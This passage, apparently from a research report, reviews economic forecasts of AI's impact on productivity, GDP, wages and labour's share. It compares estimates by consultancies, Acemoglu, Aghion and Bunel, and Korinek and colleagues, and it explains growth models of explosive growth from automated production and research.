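| McKinsey, 2026 | Share of each occupation's work | All work where AI is cheaper | $2.52 trillion a year |
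| BCG, 2026 | International Labour Organization's exposure scores | The path of the internet in the UK | £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years |

Better data cannot fully replace these judgements, because nobody can observe how companies will use AI in 2035. The consulting firms and banks could state how confident they are, but none attaches probabilities to its scenarios. Goldman Sachs's range of 0.3 to about 3 percentage points a year reflects the uncertainty, but a reader can't tell whether 3 points has a one-in-four or a one-in-fifty chance. Without probabilities, a government or an investor can't calculate the expected value it would need.

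A single document can present these gains as potential in one place and certain in another. PwC writes that world GDP "could be up to 14% higher" and, shortly afterwards, that AI "will specifically enhance GDP by 26.1%" in China. PwC also says it makes no claim about the world's long-run growth rate, but The Global Treasurer headlined its article on the result *PwC sees AI boosting global growth*.

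### Does commercial interest inflate the numbers?

PwC, McKinsey and BCG all sell advice on adopting AI, and Goldman Sachs earns fees when technology companies raise money, so a large estimate is good advertising for all four. This incentive probably matters most where evidence is thin and several choices are defensible, such as whether to include PwC's demand effects or which end of a range to use. It can also affect the evidence, because technology vendors and consultants often supply the case studies of how AI affects companies (Belfer Center, 2026). BCG drew on its own client cases, and consultants have little reason to write up failed projects.

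In PwC's finding about trust, the scenario with the most responsible companies produces the largest gain. PwC's specialists chose both the mix of companies and the strength of the links in the model, so the result is not independent evidence for the advice on responsible AI that PwC sells.

Still, the firms' commercial interest doesn't show that their numbers are wrong, and independent estimates fall both above and below BCG's. BCG's gains correspond to a rise of about 2 to 5 percent in total factor productivity over ten years, roughly three to seven times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent for the United States. But BCG reports that its figures are lower than those in comparable UK scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that doesn't sell AI advice.

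The firms publish different amounts of detail. Anyone with the official UK statistics could repeat most of BCG's calculation and change the inputs. PwC describes its 2017 equations at length, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind its adoption dates because it is in a proprietary index. The firms also publish unwelcome findings. The Next Web reports that in PwC's 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56 percent said they had gained nothing from their AI investments, and only 12 percent had seen both higher revenue and lower costs.

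### How have the forecasts held up?

PwC's 2017 estimate can now be partly tested, and its timing looks too optimistic. PwC expected AI's productivity gain in North America to peak around 2025 and still be worth 6.7 percent of GDP in 2030, which implies that productivity gains alone should have raised output by at least 6.7 percent by the middle of the decade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". An effect as large as PwC's should be easier to see, although an exact comparison is impossible because PwC defined AI very broadly and included a lot of robotics.

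PwC was also valuing a different set of products. It left out any technology nobody had conceived of in 2017, and its examples include driverless cars, film recommendations and customer-service chatbots. If world GDP is 14 percent higher in 2030 because of AI, much of the gain will have come from systems that write text and software, which the report barely mentions.

Estimates of what AI can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. An analysis in World Economic Forum (2026) revises the same team's estimates of job exposure from when generative AI appeared. Exposure was expected to rise by 2 percent a year, but it rose by 9 percent and within three years had passed the projection for the whole decade. The analysis now calculates that AI could affect US work worth $4.5 trillion, but stresses that companies have yet to turn most of this into measurable results. McKinsey's *The decision dividend*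 similarly reports that most organisations see little or no effect on their earnings, which it attributes to companies adding AI tools to old processes instead of redesigning the work.

Goldman Sachs's 7 percent estimate is harder to judge, because its ten-year period begins only when about half of businesses use generative AI. It is unclear whether that has happened, because survey results differ widely. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 89 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI in some form, and 44 percent of those using it had at least begun to scale it up. The official UK survey that BCG used found that only 35 percent of firms used any AI. Goldman Sachs's later research suggests that the effect on US GDP may start in 2027, in which case the 7 percent could not be fully tested until the late 2030s.

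## How do economists add up savings on single tasks?

Academic economists, much like BCG, multiply the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. They justify this with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. The theorem lets them calculate what a saving on one task is worth to the whole economy without a large system of equations like PwC's.

### Hulten's theorem

The theorem concerns total factor productivity (TFP). For small changes,

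Gain in TFP = the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of GDP × the percentage fall in its cost)

Suppose an economy spends 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper. The same bookkeeping now takes 10 percent less labour and equipment. That frees resources worth 0.2 percent of GDP to produce something else, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. If AI also makes translation 30 percent cheaper, and translation accounts for 0.1 percent of GDP, TFP rises by another 0.03 percent.

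Economists can leave what the bookkeepers do next out of the sum because, in a competitive economy, an hour of labour is worth about as much in one use as in another. Otherwise, firms would already have moved it to the better use. The freed hours are therefore worth roughly what firms used to pay for them. AI has the same effect on TFP whether it replaces the bookkeepers or helps them work faster, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

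Real markets are not perfectly competitive, so the result is an approximation. It also becomes less accurate as the savings grow, because a task's share of spending usually changes when the task gets much cheaper.

A very large saving on a minor task therefore adds little to TFP. Even free translation would raise TFP by only about 0.1 percent in the invented economy. AI has to cut costs across a large part of GDP to produce a large gain.

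### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI by multiplying four averages:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The 20 percent figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged which tasks a language model could make much faster, either by doing them or by helping the worker.

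The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that, at current costs, US firms would save money by adopting AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this share to AI in general.

The 27 percent is the average of the gains found in two studies of generative AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) found a gain of 40 percent among professionals, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found 14 percent among customer-service workers.

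The 53.5 percent is labour's share of value added, adjusted because AI affects some industries more than others. The calculation includes it because the studies measured savings in labour, while rent and equipment cost as much as before.

The first two numbers together give the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years, 4.6 percent, and the other two give the average saving there, 14.4 percent. The result is sensitive to small revisions. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft had a gain of 0.71 percent, which is what the formula gives with a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent.

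### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a tool that lets readers change the inputs, compares the two sets of numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
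|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of all costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but these ratios multiply to produce the gap. On a log scale, the difference in exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the difference in labour's share accounts for almost none.

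Exposure is also the weakest part of Aghion and Bunel's case. They take their 60 percent figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks people do. A job that depends on reading and reasoning can score as exposed even if AI could do only part of the work. Goldman Sachs likewise found that the share of jobs exposed was far larger than the share of work exposed. Aghion and Bunel also cite Gmyrek and colleagues (2023), who rated tasks and found 18.5 percent exposure in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure.

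The task ratings also support a higher figure than 20 percent. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but puts 40 percent of US labour income in the exposed category. Using that figure would double Acemoglu's result if nothing else changed.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent figure is based on current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected how the share would change if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel combined those projections with an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and concluded that AI would be profitable in about half of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80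 percent.

Aghion and Bunel disagree with Acemoglu about which results to count when estimating the saving in labour costs. They included a study by Peng and colleagues (2023) that found a gain of 55.8 percent for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the programming task was so narrowly defined. For customer-service workers, they used the 25 percent gain reached after a few months of practice, while Acemoglu used the 14 percent gain from the first month in his average.

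Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of TFP growth a year. They compared this with two earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.3 points a year faster when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and US labour productivity grew 0.8 points faster during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. Labour productivity gains are larger than the TFP gains behind them. With BCG's conversion factor of 1.75, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP become about 1.2 points of labour productivity, so their two methods agree fairly well. The two measures are easy to mix up, as tecunningham (2025) does by listing their result as 0.68 to 1.3 percent.

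### Easy tasks and missing channels

Acemoglu is cautious mainly because researchers studied easy tasks first. When a customer asks how to reset a password, there is a right answer, and the company can see whether the customer got it. In harder work, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, the best choice depends on context, and nobody may ever find out whether the choice was right. AI has less to learn from in such cases, so he expects smaller savings. In his April 2024 draft, allowing for hard tasks lowered the forecast from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent.

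Savings may also be smaller in ordinary workplaces than in studies. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas points out that researchers often tell participants to use the AI tool and train them to use it. Many employees get no training and may not use the tool at all.

Critics reply that Acemoglu leaves out several ways AI could raise output, including by creating new tasks for people. In earlier research, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. Acemoglu's AI forecast includes no gain from new tasks, which he defends partly by arguing that some will be harmful, such as designing manipulative advertising. Drawing on research into social media, he estimates that harmful tasks could add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72 percent.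 This doesn't justify setting the value of beneficial new tasks at zero.

He also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do. Better algorithms could detect more credit-card fraud or let warehouses hold less stock, without replacing anyone. In past industrial revolutions, much of the growth came from improving processes that factories had already mechanised.

Falling costs also matter for newly automated work. Jones and Tonetti studied past automation in US industries and found that when automation is gradual, the switch from a worker to a machine itself brings no gain, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Acemoglu's formula gives each task a single saving, so a task that AI does 14 percent more cheaply in its first year is still only 14 percent cheaper in its tenth.

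Finally, AI might speed up research. Acemoglu considers large scientific advances unlikely to matter within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave research out too, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They note that AI systems have proposed new materials and predicted protein structures, but that people still have to test the results in a laboratory. They also think a few dominant technology companies could hold back growth by keeping out competitors, which would make their estimate too high.

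Falling costs seem the most serious of these objections for a ten-year forecast, because AI's price is already dropping, while the value of future jobs and discoveries is mostly guesswork.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds up savings on single tasks within a model of the US economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The model separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of US workers, from all others. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive work.

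Five inputs describe AI. Three of them determine the gain in TFP: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of that work that people actually do with AI, and the productivity gain from each use. The other two are the share of AI use that replaces the worker and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over. Two more settings control how easy it is for displaced workers to find jobs in other occupations.

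| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
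| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

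Korinek and colleagues assume the inputs for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them, but they take the starting points for mid-2026 from data. Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models suggest that AI affects about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and a US Census Bureau survey of firms suggests that people use AI for about a tenth of that work.

Korinek and colleagues measure the gain per task as a logarithm, which makes it easy to add up. A gain of 0.45 means that a worker gets 57 percent more done, or equivalently that the cost of a piece of work falls by about 36 percent. For the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives

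0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

where 0.60 is labour's share of income before AI. In the extreme scenario the same sum gives 14.4 percent, against 13.4 percent in the full model, so it is still a decent guide even for a very large change.

The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast. Its gain of 0.30 is a cost saving of 26 percent, compared with his 27 percent, and AI affects 4 percent of tasks instead of 4.6 percent. The result is therefore almost the same, but it arrives by 2030, several years earlier than in his forecast. MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains into yearly rates of 0.12 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points falls between the last two.

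### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In every scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP, because AI also increases the amount of capital. A firm that automates a task needs chips and software in place of a worker, and higher returns attract more investment.

In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 0.4 × 13.8, or 5.5 percent, to output. Adding the 3.1 percent from TFP gives 8.6 percent. Higher unemployment reduces this slightly, to roughly the 8.3 percent in the model.

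More than half of the gain thus depends on how quickly the economy can build and finance equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. They admit that this is more than historical saving rates would allow within five years, but argue that companies can raise money worldwide for computing capacity and build it in a year or two. If the stock grew by only 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price, the gain in GDP would fall from 8.3 to 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and from 32 to 21 percent in the extreme one. The average wage in the extreme scenario would then be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher.

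### Why labour's share falls

Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme scenario because a firm that automates a task no longer pays any wage for it, even when the saving is small.

AI does 30 percent of the work that people did before and replaces the worker in 90 percent of those cases, so 27 percent of labour's tasks move to machines. Those tasks used to earn about 16 of labour's 60 points of national income. Machines do them at less than half the cost. Customers buy more of the cheaper work, but total spending on it still falls to about 11 points, which raises capital's share from 40 to about 51 percent. Demand for equipment also raises its rental price by roughly 16 percent, which adds another 4 points to capital's share and leaves labour with 45.

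Workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, so as a group they earn about the same as they would without AI. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher, because people in a richer economy demand more building, nursing and repair work than the available workers can supply. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, could fully compensate cognitive workers.

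Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would fall by 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI, but unemployment among those workers would reach 24 percent.

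Workers could also lose a lot from a much smaller boom. If AI were only as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but disrupted jobs as much as in the extreme one, and capital were scarce, GDP would rise by 7.2 percent while total labour income would fall. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

### Why research adds so little by 2030

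Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in all three scenarios. The model holds research spending at the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a 32 percent larger economy spends 32 percent more on research. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year by 2030. After a few years of slightly faster growth, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. Even if the extra spending continued forever, the stock would end up only about 10 percent larger, because new ideas get harder to find.

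This small effect depends heavily on how Korinek and colleagues set up the model. In it, research makes workers more productive but doesn't improve AI or help it take over more tasks. Any self-improvement by AI has to be included in the assumed productivity gain per task. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth that some other models predict, and Korinek and colleagues describe their research effect as probably a lower bound.

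### What the scenarios leave out

The most important omission is probably robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios stop in 2030. The model also leaves out improvements to work that machines did before 2024, a gap critics also found in Acemoglu's forecast. It has no recessions, financial crises, political resistance or catastrophic risks from AI. Laid-off workers in the model don't cut their spending and so put other people out of work, as they might in a real downturn. The model also excludes the boost to demand from building data centres and, like most estimates in terms of GDP, the value of AI to people at home.

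The starting value for labour's share is a conventional round number. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, presumably using a different definition. Using 53 percent in the Hulten sum would lower each TFP gain by about a tenth.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI for the work it can do, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a different kind of job.

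The typical respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, to do 40 percent of the work it could do, and to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. In the model, the median respondent's answers imply a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

Korinek and colleagues calculated these figures from the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, none of which asked for a GDP forecast. The figures therefore depend on how the answers were converted. Six tasks out of eight, for example, became 71 percent of cognitive work. But when the survey asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their hours. That would be about 17 percent of all work in the economy,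 less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate what AI can do in their own jobs, or they may know about parts of the work that a list of eight tasks leaves out.

### Who made and checked the model

Anthropic sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in estimates that make AI look important. Korinek and colleagues also used Claude as a research and writing assistant. But their model's extreme scenario produces 18 percent unemployment among cognitive workers, a result unlikely to help Anthropic sell to the businesses that employ them. They publish every equation and input, and readers can enter their own numbers in an online version.

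Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public summary of the research, names 18 outside economists who commented on a draft. They were Acemoglu, Restrepo (his co-author on the research into new tasks), David Autor, David Romer, David Wiczer, Ben Jones, Ben Moll, Lukas Althoff, Lukas Freund, Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Pete Klenow, Chris Tonetti, Joe Hazell, Kurt Mitman, Danial Lashkari, Tom Cunningham and Ludo Visschers. Anthropic also thanks Tomas Philipson. It did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

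Several reviewers pointed out that AI may raise the returns to capital and that wages may diverge between occupations, and the model now includes both effects. The reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

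The summary overstates at least one of the paper's figures. It gives the GDP gain implied by the typical survey response as 10 percent, while the paper gives 8.6 percent.

### Do the older inputs still hold?

Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, chose his inputs in 2024, mostly from studies of the AI of 2022 and 2023. Evidence from 2026 suggests that several of those inputs are now too low.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of projects.

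That percentage can't replace the 20 percent in Acemoglu's formula. Remote freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, and the index counts only projects that AI finishes alone, while Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks where AI helps. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year makes it hard to defend any measure of exposure that stays fixed for ten years. It also weakens the argument about easy tasks, since these projects are much longer and less tidy than the ones in the early studies.

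The evidence on costs weakens the 23 percent figure even more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 percent. Aghion and Bunel assumed an annual drop of 22 percent, and the fastest projection by Svanberg and colleagues used 50 percent. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

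However, besides paying to run a model, firms have to connect it to their data, reorganise the work and pay people to check the results, and these other costs don't fall 13-fold every year. For many tasks, checking may soon cost far more than the AI itself. So the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable probably won't approach 100 percent, but the 80 percent in the fastest projection now looks more realistic than 23 percent.

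Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 2.3 percent over ten years if 80 percent replaces his 23 percent and his other inputs stay the same. Also using the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 40 percent for exposure raises the gain to 4.6 percent. These two defensible changes would close most of the gap with Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent, even without their 60 percent for exposure.

Data on actual use support the same conclusion. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, people were already using AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in the economy in mid-2026 (a tenth of 14 percent). They assume that each use saves 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which by the same formula implies a TFP gain so far of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent, or roughly half of what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. The estimate is rough because it uses records from a single AI developer to judge which tasks AI affects and assumes that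 ordinary users save as much time as people in trials. If they save only half as much, the gain so far would be about a quarter of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast.

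## When do growth models predict explosive growth?

Growth models predict explosive growth when an economy can build everything it needs to expand. Explosive growth means growth of roughly 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles every 2.6 years. Today's economies can't build everything they need to expand because they need workers, who can't be manufactured.

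A growth model describes how this year's output turns into next year's machines and ideas. Acemoglu's formula does not include this feedback, and Korinek and colleagues' 2030 scenarios include only a weak form of it.

### Why growth is steady today

The US economy has grown steadily at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Economists attribute this steadiness to two limits.

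Labour is one limit on growth. If machines contribute a third of production and an economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about 26 percent (2 to the power of one-third). Twice as many machines also wear out each year. Eventually all saving goes into replacing old machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

The other limit is that ideas get harder to find. Economists describe research with an idea production function:

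growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast each time technology doubles.

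A fixed number of researchers therefore makes ever slower progress. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, their number has to keep growing too:

steady growth of technology = (λ / β) × growth in the number of researchers

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a literature review, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of about one-third for the US economy. At that ratio, technology improves by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year.

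Growth has not always been steady. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas. If people are treated as something the economy produces, the same equations roughly describe how world population growth accelerated over a million years. Data on the distant past are poor, so this history supports the models only loosely. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy builds more machines.

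### Automated production

If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, output depends only on things the economy can build. Its growth rate is then

growth = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Suppose an economy saves 30 percent of its output, every dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of the machinery wears out each year:

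0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent a year

If better machines produce a dollar of output per dollar of machinery, growth rises to

0.3 × 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.25, or 25 percent a year

The 10 percent growth requires no new ideas. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, because no shortage of workers limits production.

If technology also keeps improving, growth speeds up every year. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. The acceleration can be slow. If output per unit of capital improved by 2 percent a year, the annual growth rate of the machine stock would take 35 years to rise from 10 to 25 percent.

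Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how cheap. They assumed that technology stands still and that the economy can build AI workers as well as ordinary capital. By their calculation, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI system that replaces one worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

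They estimated the cost at about $15,000, using current hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that cost, a savings rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as Erdil and Besiroglu partly acknowledge. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is also within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. At a savings rate of 20 percent, the model would then give growth of about 6 percent a year. The $15,000 estimate also excludes robots. An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required savings rate would be over 80 percent. The estimate leaves out depreciation as well. If machines and chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, the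 economy would have to save about 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite computing costs that halve about every two and a half years, which would make AI workers 16 times cheaper in a decade. Robots may also get cheaper as factories make more of them. If wages keep rising, expensive machines eventually become worth building, so Trammell and Korinek expect full automation at some point even if costs don't fall sharply.

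Growth could start to accelerate before machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled an economy in which machines take over one task after another until none is left. Trammell and Korinek explain that if the range of tasks machines can do grows fast enough relative to the supply of machines, there are too few machines to do all those tasks. People and machines then work on the same tasks, so an extra machine is as good as an extra worker, and the economy grows as if automation were complete. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages first rise, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't yet do, and then fall and stagnate at a low level.

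### Automated research

Now suppose machines replace researchers but people still produce the goods. As technology improves, output grows, and the economy can afford proportionally more machine researchers. R in the idea production function then rises in line with A, which gives

growth rate of technology = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates without limit if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research are greater than one. If the returns are less than one, each improvement leads to too little extra research for the next one to come as quickly.

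If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times harder, but the richer economy has only twice as many machine researchers, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate. If β is instead 0.5, progress gets only 1.4 times harder while research still doubles, so growth speeds up by a factor of 1.4. If the first doubling then takes ten years, the next takes seven, then five, then three and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 34 years.

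This is the "Type II" explosion of Aghion and colleagues, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Real output can't be infinite, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until it ran into something the model leaves out. Their example assumes, in this notation, that λ is 1 and β is below 1, which makes the returns to research greater than one. The estimate of those returns for the US economy is one-third. This difference is the main reason Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough for a dramatic acceleration, while automating research alone may not be. With returns of one-third, automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from a third to half of the rate of population growth.

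A temporary burst is still likely. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production as well, and after that rapid growth would no longer depend on the returns to research.

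Partial automation of production also makes the condition easier to meet. If machines and people can replace each other with an elasticity of one, the condition for an explosion with automated research becomes

returns to research + machines' share of production > 1

Machines and other capital now contribute about a third of production. Adding returns to research of 0.32 gives only about 0.65, and capital's share would have to rise above 68 percent for the sum to exceed one. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same threshold and think AI would push the share well above it, because it would turn labour into something the economy can build. Aghion and colleagues likewise show that a singularity doesn't require complete automation, but only if the elasticity is at least one. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would hold back everything else.

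### Are the returns to research high enough?

Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of the returns to research, which differ by a factor of about 15.

| Field | Returns to research | Machines' share of production needed |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | about 0.32 | 68% |
| US economy, allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability | about 0.6 | 40% |
| Efficiency of AI software | above 1 | none |
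| Semiconductors | about 5 | none |

The second estimate accounts for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people become researchers. AI would not have this problem, since a company can run as many copies of its best model as it has chips for. Large AI systems might also coordinate better than large groups of people, who can share what they know only by talking and writing.

The figures for software and semiconductors look high enough for an explosion, but they probably overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. The semiconductor estimate assumes that the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. The software estimate compares the fall in computing requirements with the number of researchers, but doesn't account for the growing computing power those researchers had for experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*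 (2026), limits on computing and data may slow software progress even when AI does the research.

Counting researchers may be the wrong way to measure research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is implausible. If a crowd of weak researchers can't replace a strong one, running more copies of a model matters less than making the model more capable.

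### Loops that reinforce each other

Growth can become explosive even if the returns to research don't exceed one in any single field, provided that several fields help one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors. Better chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software, so each chip produces more research. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

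In their simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the six years shouldn't be read as a forecast. The more useful finding is that the model reaches a singularity with so little automation in other sectors.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay that draws on the mathematical work of two of the same researchers, gives rough odds that three of the loops could sustain accelerating progress. The odds are about 50 percent for better AI software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for making more chips. These are judgements, but their order fits the theory, because making more chips is automated production and doesn't depend on finding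 new ideas.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also quantifies the feedback loop between AI and the economy. According to Trammell and Korinek, it predicts that AI could do nearly all research and development within several years, followed by rapid growth, though parts of the calibration are speculative.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows at a steady rate. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and if AI also does the science, somewhat faster:

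growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Growth is faster than before but steady, so there is no singularity.

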